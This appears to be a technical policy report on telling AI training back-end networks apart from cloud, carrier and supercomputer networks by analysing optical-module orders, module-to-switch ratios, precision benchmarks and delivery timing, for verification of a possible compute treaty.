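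AI builders usually choose a ratio of 1, meaning no oversubscription. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spectrum-X networks connect over a million GPUs and typically have no oversubscription. Cloud companies have more reason to save money. *RNG* (Bernardi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, explains that full capacity is too expensive at large scale, so operators tend to oversubscribe and accept the risk of congestion.

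An order doesn't list U or D, but an analyst can work out their ratio from the modules if every link is optical. The modules in the servers have a total capacity of D, and so do the leaf modules facing them. The links between leaves and spines add U at the leaf end and another U at the spine end. The total capacity of all the modules in switches is therefore S = D + 2U, which gives

U/D = (S/D − 1) ÷ 2.

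In Cisco's GB300 design for 1,152 accelerators, the back-end has 3,456 modules in switches and 1,152 in servers, all at 800G. S/D is 3, so U/D is 1. A cloud network with 3:1 oversubscription would have an S/D of about 1.67.

To use the formula, the analyst has to know which modules go into servers (their shape usually helps) and how many tiers the network has. A third tier without oversubscription raises S/D to 5, and the formula then gives 2. Any result above 1 suggests either a third tier or spare capacity. For example, NVIDIA sizes the links between back-end switches in steps of two GB300 racks, so a buyer with one rack gets the same 288 modules for these links as a buyer with two. The formula gives 2 for the buyer with one rack.

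The order also has to cover the whole network. A cloud company that replaces only its spine switches might buy 5,000 modules and 40 switches with 64 ports each. Those switches hold 2,560 modules, so nearly half of the modules must go into leaf switches the company already owns. The records would contain no server links, so U/D would be meaningless. An analyst should check for this before calculating anything.

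Counting leaf and spine switches can give the opposite of the right answer. If every port were in use, a network without oversubscription would have two leaves per spine, and a 3:1 network would have four. Cisco's back-end for 1,152 accelerators has 64 leaves and 18 spines, or about 3.6 leaves per spine, so it looks heavily oversubscribed, but many of its leaf ports are empty. The front-end of the same cluster has eight leaves and four spines, so it appears to have no oversubscription. Its real ratio is 4.5:1, and its spines also connect storage, management servers and the outside world. An AI cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has four spines per leaf, which fits neither pattern.

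### A cloud rack and a GB300 rack

U/D leaves out the size of the links, which differs even more between the two kinds of network. Take a cloud rack of 32 servers with a 200G connection each. The servers need

32 × 0.2 = 6.4 terabits per second.

At 3:1, the leaf switch needs about 2.1 terabits per second toward the spine, or three 800G ports. A GB300 rack has 72 accelerators with 800G each, so it needs

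72 × 0.8 = 57.6 terabits per second,

or 72 ports of 800G, and as many again toward the spine. Its uplinks have 27 times the capacity of the cloud rack's.

| | Cloud rack at 3:1 | GB300 rack at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity toward servers | 6.4 Tb/s | 57.6 Tb/s |
| Capacity toward the spine | 2.1 Tb/s | 57.6 Tb/s |
| 800G ports toward the spine | 3 | 72 |
| 800G modules, including those in the spine | 6 | 288 |
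| Racks that 5,000 modules would serve | 833 | 17 |

The cloud figures assume that servers connect to a leaf switch in the same rack by copper cable, which Bernardi and colleagues describe as much cheaper than optics.

Published designs suggest that 200G per server is fairly high. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's general-purpose servers have 100G each on the company's 2024 platform, up from 25G on the 2019 one. At 100G per server, the cloud rack would need only 3.2 terabits per second for its servers and two 800G ports toward the spine. Two of these servers share one 200G network card, so an analyst who assumed one server per card would count only half of the servers.

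A real switch has the same 6.4 terabits per second of server bandwidth. In a talk on Meta's data centers, Dalil describes the Wedge 400, a rack switch with 32 ports of up to 200G for servers and 16 ports of up to 400G for uplinks. The uplinks also total 6.4 terabits per second, so the owner can run the switch at 1:1 by filling all 16 uplink ports or close to 3:1 by filling six. U/D therefore has to be worked out from the number of uplink modules rather than the switch's model number.

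For the GB300 rack, NVIDIA's parts list for an eight-rack cluster also comes to 288 modules per rack. Older racks can need less bandwidth. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with 83,000 GB200 accelerators, the generation before GB300. Meta gave each accelerator 800G, twice the 400G in NVIDIA's standard GB200 design. A standard rack of 72 GB200s would need 28.8 terabits per second, still more than 13 times the cloud rack's uplink capacity.

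An order of 5,000 modules for cloud racks should also include about 833 rack switches and 40 spines, unless the company already has them. That is fewer than six modules per switch. Cisco's back-end has 4,608 modules for 82 switches, or 56 per switch. If the builder used copper between the servers and the leaves, the ratio would fall to 28, still about five times the cloud ratio. Meta's GB200 cluster also shows that a back-end doesn't need hundreds of small switches. Ardestani and colleagues allow for 5.75 back-end switches per 72 accelerators, compared with 5.1 in Cisco's design.

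The number of modules per switch is less useful when a cloud company puts large leaf switches in the middle of a row and runs fiber to servers in several racks. A 64-port leaf could use 48 ports for 192 servers at 200G and the other 16 for uplinks. Every port would hold a module, as in a well-filled back-end, so the analyst would have to rely on U/D. With 192 server modules of 200G and 80 switch modules of 800G (including 16 in the spine), the formula gives the correct U/D of 1/3.

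### The three networks of one AI cluster

An AI site also buys equipment for its front-end network and for a management network that controls and monitors the machines. The table divides NVIDIA's parts list for eight GB300 racks, or 576 accelerators, among the three networks.

| Part | Back-end | Front-end | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 44 with 64 ports of 800G | 11 with 64 ports of 800G | 16 small ones |
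| 800G modules in servers | 576 | 0 | 0 |
| 800G modules in switches | 1,728 | 696 | 4 |
| 400G modules | 0 | 336 | 0 |
| 100G modules | 0 | 216 | 32 |
| Fiber cables | 2,304 | 878 | 8 |
| Copper network cables | 0 | 0 | 568 |

The back-end has four times as many large switches as the front-end and 3.3 times as many 800G modules. It also uses one module speed throughout, while the front-end has to connect 400G servers, 100G storage and the customer's own network. Many different speeds in an order are therefore a sign of a front-end, though a complete order for an AI cluster will include a front-end too.

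The management network hardly uses 800G, but it can help with the size estimate. NVIDIA lists 71 copper management cables per rack, so an order with 568 of them would match eight racks. A buyer could get these ordinary office-grade cables anywhere, so the count helps only if the records include them.

For the same number of accelerators, Cisco's back-end also has 44 switches and 2,304 modules of 800G. Cisco built its design to meet NVIDIA's requirements, so the match is not independent confirmation, but an analyst can expect the same proportions from both suppliers. The rest of the cluster needs only 222 modules of 800G in Cisco's design, compared with 700 in NVIDIA's. Back-end modules therefore outnumber the others by about 10 to 1 in Cisco's design and 3.3 to 1 in NVIDIA's, so the size of the front-end depends heavily on the designer's choices.

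An analyst who counted all the 800G modules in NVIDIA's list as back-end modules, at four per accelerator, would estimate 751 accelerators instead of 576. With Cisco's list, the estimate would be about 630. That error matters if the treaty sets a size limit, but not for deciding whether the order is for AI.

Cable counts can also prevent the more serious mistake of taking a back-end for a cloud network. Cisco (2026) publishes a smaller design for on-premises AI clusters, which includes a cheaper, single-plane back-end. Each accelerator still has an 800G module but uses only one of the module's two 400G ports. For 1,152 accelerators, the network needs 1,728 modules in switches. An analyst who counted each server module at its full 800G would get an S/D of 1.5 and a U/D of 1/4, which looks like a cloud network with 4:1 oversubscription, even though the leaves have as much capacity going up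 as coming down.

The cable count shows that the single-plane network runs its modules at half speed. It has 2,304 fiber cables, or two per server module, one from the server to the leaf and one from the leaf to the spine. At full speed, each module would need two cables just to reach the leaves, with more for the uplinks. The two-plane version has 4,608 cables, or four per server module. When the cable count suggests half speed, the analyst should halve D before using the formula.

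### Front-end networks for AI servers

In Meta's GB200 cluster, each accelerator has 200G on the front-end and 800G on the back-end. Each server that trained DeepSeek-V3 had eight network cards for the back-end and one 400G card for a separate storage network, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. The AMD cluster also has two physically separate networks, so that reading data doesn't slow down the exchange of gradients. Its storage network provides about 200G per server.

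One rack in Meta's cluster holds 36 accelerators, which together need 7.2 terabits per second on the front-end. Ardestani and colleagues list two Wedge 400 switches per rack for this, the same model Dalil describes. On its own, the front-end of a GB200 rack therefore looks almost the same as that of a cloud rack of 32 servers, which needs 6.4 terabits per second. Meta also reserves power for supporting servers, including those for storage and data processing, equal to 10% of what the accelerator racks use. These servers have ordinary front-end connections as well.

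Converge Digest (2025) reports that Dell'Oro expected sales of front-end equipment for feeding data to AI servers to grow by more than 40% a year from 2024 to 2029. Inference adds to the demand. Models that answer long requests can save intermediate results (the KV cache) on separate storage racks instead of recalculating them, and those racks also need fast connections, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026).

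U/D separates these front-ends from back-ends only some of the time. The following table compares designs for AI servers from the two companies.

| Front-end or storage network | U/D |
|---|---|
| Cisco, cloud version, 16 GB300 racks | 0.22 |
| Cisco, on-premises version, 16 GB300 racks | 0.5 |
| NVIDIA, storage network for B300 servers | About 0.75 |
| Cisco, on-premises version, 8 GB300 racks | 1 |
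| NVIDIA, 8 GB300 racks | Above 1 |

The two Cisco on-premises networks differ only because the larger one uses the same 12 main switches for twice as many racks. For the storage network, NVIDIA gives a ratio near 4:3 on the AI server side and 1:1 on the storage device side. In NVIDIA's eight-rack GB300 front-end, the links between switches carry about 205 terabits per second, compared with 115 for the links to the GB300 servers.

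So a U/D of 1 does not prove that a network is a back-end, even within an AI site. The speed of the server links is a better guide, since all five networks in the table connect servers at 400G or less per port, while current GB300 back-ends use 800G modules in the servers. For a verifier looking for AI sites, confusing a site's front-end and back-end networks does little harm.

Storage for ordinary customers is a greater problem. In the cloud version of Cisco's design, each storage server has four 200G ports. A leaf switch has 32 ports of 200G facing the storage servers and 16 ports of 400G facing the spine, so U/D is 1. A rack of 32 such servers would need 25.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the cloud rack and almost half as much as the GB300 rack. A cloud company building a large storage service could therefore resemble an AI builder on both U/D and capacity per rack. The parts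 list would still differ, because Cisco's storage servers take 200G modules and its storage leaves are 32-port switches with QSFP-DD sockets.

### Cloud networks without oversubscription at the leaf

Some cloud networks have no oversubscription at the leaf even with ordinary servers. Facebook (now Meta) described a design called F16 in which each rack had 1.6 terabits per second toward the servers and the same toward the rest of the network. The speeds are out of date, but the design shows that a large operator was willing to pay for full uplink capacity long before the current AI boom.

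A network can also have full capacity at the leaf and less higher up. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with a small three-tier network where the leaves have equal capacity up and down, but the links to the top tier have a third as much. The whole network is oversubscribed 3:1, even though U/D at the leaf is 1.

Amazon's newer design, RNG, weakens the test further. It is now the default for most workloads at Amazon and has no spine. Each rack switch connects directly to many others, chosen partly at random, and the switches relay traffic for one another. In one simulated example, 1,000 switches each connect 64 servers at 100G and have 64 uplinks of the same speed. U/D is 1, but the network is oversubscribed 3.25:1 because much of the uplink capacity carries traffic for other racks. Amazon keeps its real ratio confidential.

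An RNG order also stands out because it contains rack switches but no spines. It may include ShuffleBoxes, passive devices that mix the fibers from many switches so that technicians don't have to run a separate cable between each pair. Bernardi and colleagues leave large-scale AI training for future work, so for now a delivery of ShuffleBoxes points to a cloud front-end. An order without them could still be for an RNG network, because Amazon built its first two with ordinary patch panels.

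RNG also needs relatively few modules per switch. Amazon splits each 400G port into four 100G links, so 64 uplinks take sixteen 400G modules. By comparison, a switch in Cisco's back-end accounts for fifty-six 800G modules. Even a cloud rack with full uplink capacity needs only 6.4 terabits per second, a ninth of what a GB300 rack needs.

Nobody has published how often cloud companies build leaves without oversubscription. Amazon may do so by default, so a U/D near 1 is probably only weak evidence of a back-end on its own. It is stronger evidence when the uplinks also carry tens of terabits per second per rack, and the two together would be strong evidence against an ordinary cloud front-end.

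### Back-ends with oversubscription

A low U/D does not prove that a network is a cloud network either. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta training network that spans several buildings, each containing several zones. The links between zones and between buildings are oversubscribed by 2.8:1. In the earlier network for Llama 3, Meta's previous generation of models, the ratio between zones was 7:1. Training software can tolerate this oversubscription because it keeps the most frequent exchanges between nearby accelerators and sends less urgent traffic over the longer links.

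If the links inside each zone have full capacity, the three tiers of Meta's network give

S/D = 1 + 2 + 2/2.8 ≈ 3.71.

The small cloud network from Amazon's paper gives

S/D = 1 + 2 + 2/3 ≈ 3.67.

The proportions are almost the same, so an analyst could not tell these two networks apart by measuring U/D from a parts list. The analyst would have to compare capacity per rack or look at the modules in the servers.

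A builder could oversubscribe the network much more heavily. *MonkeyTree* (2026) examines clusters in which many training jobs share the same accelerators, and proposes moving jobs so that fewer compete for the same links. In its test of a 2,048-GPU cluster, jobs were on average less than 0.3% slower at 16:1 oversubscription, where U/D is about 0.06, far below the usual cloud figure. Even the slowest 1% of jobs came within 5% of the performance of a method that spreads packets over all available links.

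This result applies to clusters with many jobs, so a government training one very large model might not get the same benefit. But it could accept some loss of speed to make a secret cluster look like a cloud network. For 1,152 accelerators, a back-end at 16:1 would need 2,448 modules of 800G instead of 4,608. Nearly half of the 2,448 would still be in the servers, where an ordinary cloud company has little use for 800G. The disguise would work better if the government also used copper for the server links, leaving only the 144 modules between the switches.

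### Orders that combine several networks

Large buyers often order for several sites at once, which makes U/D an average across those sites, weighted by server capacity. Combining the networks of one AI cluster changes U/D only slightly. In Cisco's cluster of 1,152 accelerators, the 800G modules in all the switches and the 800G and 400G modules in the GB300 servers give a U/D of 0.86, compared with 1 for the back-end alone.

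Combining an AI cluster with a much larger cloud business is more misleading. Suppose a company orders equipment for 432 cloud racks at 3:1 and for one back-end with 1,152 accelerators. The cloud racks have 2,764.8 terabits per second toward the servers and 921.6 toward the spine. The back-end has 921.6 in each direction. Together,

U/D = (921.6 + 921.6) ÷ (2,764.8 + 921.6) = 0.5.

An analyst could easily take this for a cloud network with 2:1 oversubscription, even though the AI cluster uses 4,608 of the 7,200 modules.

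Subtracting the back-end's modules from the order works better than averaging across the whole order. If the order includes 1,152 server-side 800G modules, a back-end without oversubscription would use those plus 3,456 switch modules. That leaves 2,592 modules for 432 rack switches, or six per switch, which is what a cloud rack with 3:1 oversubscription would use. If the builder has used copper between the accelerators and the leaf switches, there are no server-side modules to base the calculation on, and the analyst needs delivery addresses to separate the two networks.

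## Ruling out conventional supercomputers

The capacity ratios that identify a cloud front-end work less well for identifying a supercomputer built for physics or weather. But most of the largest supercomputers use few or no 800G modules, and there are so few of these machines that an analyst can check them individually. Newer national supercomputers are harder to classify because they use the same parts as AI clusters and serve both science and AI.

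### How a physics machine is wired

Suppose each accelerator simulates a cube of air 512 cells on a side and stores ten 8-byte numbers per cell. At every time step it sends its neighbors the values on its six faces:

6 × 512² × 10 × 8 ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ bytes,

or 126 megabytes. A 200G link carries that in about 5 milliseconds. If the whole step takes 50 milliseconds, an 800G link would shorten it by less than 4, which is a poor return on four times the bandwidth. Larger cubes need even less network for the work they do, because doubling the edge multiplies the calculation by eight and the exchange by only four. Some simulations rely on Fourier transforms, which make every accelerator exchange data with many distant ones, and these do strain the network.

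Since most messages go to a few neighbors, designers can also save on long links. Many use a *dragonfly* topology, which sorts the switches into groups. Every switch links directly to every other switch in its group, and every group links directly to every other group. A message takes at most one hop inside its own group, one between groups and one inside the destination group. A group can fit into one or a few cabinets, so all the links inside it can be copper, and only the links between groups need optics.

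A layout close to that of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 74 groups. Each contains 32 switches and 512 accelerators, and four 200G links join every two groups. That makes

74 × 73 ÷ 2 × 4 = 10,804

optical links, with 21,608 ends, for 37,888 accelerators. The optics at those ends come to about 114 gigabits per second for each accelerator. In Cisco's GB300 design, four 800G modules per accelerator come to 3,200, or 28 times as much.

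The dragonfly and Cisco's smaller GB300 network need similar numbers of switches, with 16 and 14 accelerators per switch respectively. But each dragonfly switch has about nine optical link ends on average, compared with 56 modules per switch in Cisco's design. An order for the dragonfly, like one for Amazon's RNG network, would also contain no spine switches.

Frontier uses HPE's Slingshot network, which is based on Ethernet but built around HPE's own switch chips. The current version, Slingshot-11, runs each port at 200G, and HPE supplies the switches and cables with the computer. A cable that combines two of these links carries 400G, so a Slingshot-11 machine does not need 800G modules between its accelerators. HPE's next version doubles the port speed to 400G, so a connector with two links will be an 800G part.

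### Four supercomputers beside a GB300 cluster

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), part of a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, gives each system's network and its number of cores. An analyst can work out the number of accelerators from the cores. Each accelerator in El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 24 processor cores and 228 graphics units, and the ranking counts them all. El Capitan therefore has

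11,340,000 ÷ 252 = 45,000

accelerators, or 11,250 nodes (the individual computers in the system) with four each. The laboratory's own figure of 11,136 nodes is 1% lower. For Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, the same method gives exactly the 10,624 nodes that the laboratory publishes.

| System | Nodes | Accelerators | Network links per node | Bandwidth per accelerator | Topology |
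|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 11,250 | 45,000 | 4 × 200G | 200G | Dragonfly |
| Frontier | 9,604 | 38,416 | 4 × 200G | 200G | Dragonfly |
| Aurora | 10,624 | 63,744 | 8 × 200G | 267G | Dragonfly |
| JUPITER Booster | 5,884 | 23,536 | 4 × 200G | 200G | Dragonfly+ |
| Cisco GB300 design, 64 racks | 1,152 | 4,608 | 4 × 800G | 800G | Leaf and spine |

The first three use Slingshot-11. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, uses NVIDIA's InfiniBand, with switches from the generation that takes 800G modules with two 400G ports each. JUPITER has a Dragonfly+ topology, in which each group is a small leaf-and-spine network and the spines link the groups.

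JUPITER's module count is therefore worth estimating. Assume copper between the servers and the leaves and no oversubscription above them. Each accelerator then needs 200G of optics at three points: on the leaf facing the spine, on the spine facing the leaf, and on the spine facing other groups. That is 600G, or three quarters of a module:

23,536 × 0.75 ≈ 17,650 modules.

The 64-rack GB300 cluster needs 18,432 modules. A supercomputing center and an AI company could therefore place almost the same order, although the center would have five times as many accelerators. Their server connections would help to tell them apart. JUPITER's server connections run at 200G each, so its builder could split each 800G switch port four ways. The GB300 cluster needs an 800G module for every accelerator unless its builder uses copper for those connections.

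A supercomputer with lower bandwidth can still be useful for AI. JUPITER's accelerators are GH200s, each roughly equal to one H100 for AI work, while a GB300 counts as about 2.25. Per H100-equivalent, the GB300 cluster has 356G of bandwidth and JUPITER has 200G, a much smaller gap than in the table. Swiss researchers trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on Alps, a Slingshot machine in Switzerland. Judging by its core count, Alps has 10,400 GH200s, which gives it about the same AI computing power as the 64-rack GB300 cluster. A verifier who searched only for 800G modules could miss a site like Alps.

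### How few machines are large enough

Supercomputers with thousands of 800G modules are rare. JUPITER scores 1,000 petaflop/s on the ranking's main test (one petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ calculations per second), or about 42 teraflop/s per accelerator. With three quarters of a module per accelerator, 5,000 modules would serve about 6,670 accelerators. At JUPITER's rate per accelerator, a machine of that size would score about 280 petaflop/s, and only about twelve systems on the November 2026 list score higher.

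Six of those twelve are Slingshot machines in the top ten. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the top ten hasn't changed since June. LUMI in Finland also uses Slingshot, and South Korea's new HANGANG probably does too, because it is built on the same HPE platform as Alps. China's LineShine and Japan's Fugaku use their own networks. The other two are JUPITER and Eagle, an InfiniBand system that Microsoft runs in its cloud.

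InfiniBand is far more common lower down the list. NVIDIA counted its own networking equipment, mostly InfiniBand, in 376 of the 500 systems in June 2026. The InfiniBand Trade Association's *InfiniBand and RoCE Connect 71% of All TOP500 Supercomputers* reports that 71% of the systems on the November 2025 list used InfiniBand or RoCE, the kind of Ethernet that AI clusters use. Slingshot systems alone had 46.3% of that list's computing power, according to IEEE ComSoc. The two measures differ because most InfiniBand systems are small. KAIROS in Toulouse, number 445 in June, has 64 accelerators and would need 48 modules at JUPITER's ratio of modules to accelerators.

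New systems are scarce too, with only 27 on the November list, the fewest ever. *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (ServerNews, 2026) counts only 27 systems, new or old, that reach 100 petaflop/s. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the organizers think growth has moved to "AI factories". When a buyer says that 5,000 modules are for a scientific supercomputer, the analyst can therefore ask which one, then check its size and network.

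A supercomputer may exist without appearing on the TOP500 list, because owners choose whether to submit results. LineShine first appeared on the list in June 2026, at number one. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones, a gap that probably reflects who submits results more than who builds supercomputers. For a country that stays off the list, the analyst would need declarations or national budgets instead.

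A place on the list doesn't show that a system is for science either. Eagle's core count matches 14,400 H100s. A three-tier network connecting them would need about 36,000 optical modules at 800G in the switches alone, or 2.5 per accelerator. ServerNews reports that one newcomer to the list is a China Telecom cloud platform with Chinese MetaX accelerators.

### National machines built for both uses

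In 2025, the US Department of Energy announced several supercomputers that break the old pattern. One is Doudna, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, with NVIDIA's Rubin accelerators and 800G InfiniBand. Another is Equinox, at Argonne, with 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators. If Argonne wired Equinox like Cisco's three-tier GB300 network, it would need 60,000 modules. Its accelerators would total 22,500 H100-equivalents, at 2.25 each, well above the 10,000 at which satellite detection becomes easier.

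According to 翁, the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025, aims to use the supercomputers of national laboratories and private companies for both AI and scientific research. NVIDIA attributes its high share of new systems to customers' preference for machines that combine AI and simulation. It has an interest in saying so because it sells such machines, but the announced designs are consistent with the claim.

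A supercomputer with accelerators uses the same optics whether it runs climate models or trains language models. An optics order can show that a site will be capable of large training runs, and a verifier should treat the site accordingly, but evidence of its purpose has to come from other sources.

### Tenders, acceptance tests and user records

Publicly funded centers usually buy through tenders. A tender for a physics machine might list the weather or fluid-dynamics programs it must run and the speed required for each, while a tender for an AI machine might specify how fast it must train a language model. The center normally repeats these tests before accepting the system, so an inspector could ask for the results and compare them with the tender.

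Arithmetic precision helps distinguish conventional supercomputers from AI clusters. Many physics programs need 64-bit numbers to keep small errors from building up over millions of steps, but AI training works with 16 bits or fewer. The ranking's main test uses 64-bit arithmetic. A companion test, HPL-MxP, does much of the work at lower precision and then corrects the answer to the same accuracy. The ratio between the two scores shows which kind of arithmetic the hardware favors.

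| System | 64-bit score (exaflop/s) | Mixed-precision score (exaflop/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| El Capitan | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| SoftBank's CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

LineShine has no accelerators. Its designers used 45,360 large processors because, as 翁 explains, US export controls kept them from getting American GPUs. CHIE-4 belongs to a Japanese telecom and technology company and has about 4,100 B200s. It would rank low among large supercomputers by 64-bit speed per unit of AI capability, but it reaches 42% of JUPITER's score on the mixed-precision test with about a sixth as many accelerators.

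GB300s are even more specialized for AI. NVIDIA cut their 64-bit performance to roughly 1.4 teraflop/s per accelerator, from about 40 in the GB200. The 4,608 accelerators in Cisco's 64-rack design would together peak at only about 6.4 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic. Some simulations do work at low precision or emulate 64-bit arithmetic in software, so a buyer who says such a cluster is for physics should have to name the programs it will run. A high ratio of low-precision to 64-bit performance still shows only what the hardware is good at, not how it will be used. JUPITER, for example, has a moderate ratio but could train a large model.

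User records come closest to showing what a machine is for, but annual totals can mislead. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for training its V3 model on H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. Spread over all of JUPITER's accelerators, with no loss of efficiency, that is

2,800,000 ÷ 23,536 ≈ 119 hours,

or five days. A center could spend more than 98% of the year on science and still train such a model. An inspector would therefore need records of individual jobs, above all those that occupy thousands of accelerators for days, and some way to check that the job descriptions are true.

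The mix of work also changes after a machine opens. *SC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), an account of the field's main conference, describes users who began running AI coding agents on supercomputers before most centers were ready for them. Many centers now also offer AI models to their users as a service. So heavy AI use at a declared scientific site is no longer a sign of deception, and much of it is inference. Lockwood also describes a Harvard study that sampled the programs running on login computers five times a second and found that agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did. The study covered ordinary user activity rather than training, but it shows that system logs can reveal kinds of use that purchase records can't.

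### An old attempt to draw the line in law

Export-control officials faced a related problem long before 800G, because a buyer who couldn't get a license for a powerful computer might link many weaker ones. Entry 4A003.g, which appears in American, British and EU control lists, covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections. It applies to one-way data rates above 2.0 gigabytes per second per link. It excludes connections inside a computer, passive equipment such as plain cables, and the controllers that connect a computer to a network.

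The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012) made paragraph g of entry 4A003 eligible for an exception that allowed exports to civilian users without an individual license. The United States abolished that exception in 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) has since amended the entry, but the speed threshold in paragraph g is still 2.0 gigabytes per second.

That threshold equals 16 gigabits per second. An 800G port is 50 times as fast, and even the 25G port on an old cloud server exceeds it. Speed therefore no longer excludes anything in a modern data center, and the outcome depends on the words "specially designed".

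An InfiniBand or Slingshot switch is the most plausible candidate for paragraph g, because its main purpose is to join computers into a larger system. The argument is much weaker for an Ethernet switch such as Cisco's N9364E-SG2-O, which also works in front-end networks. Manufacturers may classify even specialized switches elsewhere on the list. Intel's *Encryption Classification Report 5A992-5D992* (2018) puts a 48-port switch for Omni-Path, Intel's former supercomputer network, under 5A002, an entry for encryption products. That classification doesn't settle whether paragraph g could also apply. For any current model, an exporter would need a classification from the manufacturer or the licensing authority.

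The entry probably doesn't cover 800G modules, because the same module works in a carrier's router, a cloud spine and an AI cluster. American rules also exempt many parts that a manufacturer developed for both controlled and uncontrolled equipment. The exclusion for passive parts doesn't help the seller, since a module isn't passive. Server network cards fall under the exclusion for network controllers.

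Raising the threshold to, say, 50 gigabytes per second would exempt old servers but still cover the 800G ports of cloud companies and carriers. It would also miss a back-end built from 400G ports, which carry exactly 50. A reporting rule based on the total capacity delivered to one address would work better. Under that rule, 5,000 modules of 800G would count the same as 10,000 of 400G, and a carrier's 40 modules for a long route would fall far below any sensible limit.

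## What order timing shows

Supplier records usually show when a buyer placed an order and when the goods shipped. An AI builder wants all 5,000 modules for a cluster at about the time the accelerators arrive, while a carrier might spread the same number over hundreds of sites and several years. When supply is normal, this difference helps an analyst tell the two buyers apart. In late 2026, optics are so scarce that analysts can learn little from order dates and need to interpret delivery dates more carefully.

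### How each buyer normally buys

Carriers budget by the year and plan routes over several years, so their total spending changes slowly. LightCounting expected it to stay flat or fall 1% in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc. Spending by individual carriers varies more. AT&T spent 16% more in the second quarter than a year earlier and Comcast spent 20% more, but both were investing more in broadband access, which needs few 800G modules.

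Carrier spending also moves in longer cycles. Lightwave's *Ciena's CEO said telcos had underinvested in their networks* reports that carriers are buying optical equipment again after several years of low growth that followed the pandemic and its supply problems. A sudden large order from a carrier may therefore be a return to normal spending. The analyst can ask for the route plan, which should be much older than the order. According to a white paper by the network operator RETN, summarized in EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026), carriers now start coordinating for AI projects outside the established data-center hubs two to five years before operations begin, up from one to two years.

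Cloud companies replace servers and switches in cycles, but there is little public evidence on how long the cycles last. Meta's 2019 and 2024 server platforms suggest about five years, though Meta may have had another platform in between. A company that replaces a fifth of its racks every year would buy at a fairly steady rate. Amazon's total spending is consistent with this. It invested $54.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, close to the $55 billion quarterly average implied by its forecast of $220 billion for the year. But those figures include buildings and accelerators, so they are weak evidence about network equipment. Replacement cycles may also account for fewer of the orders in future, since Dell'Oro Group describes the AI-related growth in front-end networks as new expansion.

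A supercomputing center usually buys one machine through a public tender, so it should receive most of its optics in one or a few large deliveries and then almost none for years. This is an inference from how tenders work, because the centers don't publish delivery schedules for their optics. Timing can't distinguish such a machine from an AI cluster, but a public purchase should have a tender that predates the order.

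AI builders need accelerators, networks, power and cooling at about the same time. Applied Optoelectronics' *AOI Receives New Order for 800G Data Center Transceivers* gives a rare public example. In March 2026, a large cloud company ordered more than $53 million of 800G modules for what the manufacturer called a "GPU cluster buildup". Shipments were to start in the second quarter and end by the middle of the third, at most four and a half months later. At $600 per module (half of what Wang and colleagues assumed for 1.6T), the order would contain about 88,000 modules, enough for 22,000 GB300 accelerators. The customer planned to use them in several clusters and regions, so each site would receive only part of the order.

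### Peak-to-mean

*Peak-to-mean* is the number of modules in a buyer's largest quarter divided by the number in an average quarter. A buyer who receives 40,000 modules in one quarter of a year and none in the other three averages 10,000, so the score is

40,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.

A buyer who receives 10,000 every quarter scores 1.

The highest possible score equals the number of quarters, so the same delivery of 40,000 would score 8 over two years. Scores are therefore comparable only for periods of equal length. Growth also raises the score a little. A cloud company whose purchases rise smoothly at 73% a year, the rate at which Amazon's spending grew, scores about 1.2.

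Calendar quarters can hide a peak by splitting it in two. If half of the 40,000 modules arrive in late March and the other half in early April, the score drops to 2. An analyst with monthly records can avoid this by using the three consecutive months with the highest total, whichever month they start in.

The score also doesn't depend on volume. A carrier that receives 40 modules for one route in a single delivery scores 4, the same as a buyer of 40,000.

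The score is best calculated separately for each delivery address. A company that equips four sites in turn, with 10,000 modules each, scores 1 overall but 4 at every site. The analyst also needs records from all the buyer's suppliers. LightCounting reports that cloud builders are moving from two or three optics suppliers to between five and seven, so a peak in one supplier's orders may only mean that a customer has switched suppliers.

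Even an order that is openly for AI can have a modest score. The company behind the March order later ordered another $71 million of modules, according to BriefGlance's *AOI Secures $71M Order, Backlog Doubles with Hyperscale Win*. Applied Optoelectronics expected to deliver the first order in the third quarter and the second by the end of the year. If the whole second order arrived in the fourth quarter, the deliveries would score

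71 ÷ (124 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.3.

### The lag between optics, switches and accelerators

*Lag* is the time between the arrival of the network parts and that of the accelerators at the same address. When goods come in several lots, the analyst can use the date by which half have arrived. If that date is March 1 for the modules, March 15 for the switches and April 1 for the accelerators, the lag is 31 days for the modules and 17 days for the switches.

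A short lag between an optics order and an accelerator delivery is good evidence of a back-end, since a cloud company upgrading an ordinary front-end receives no accelerators. But the timing can also be a coincidence. If a large site receives accelerators every January, May and September, nine months of the year fall within a month of a delivery, so a front-end order arriving in a random month has a 75% chance of appearing to match. The test works much better at a site that seldom receives accelerators.

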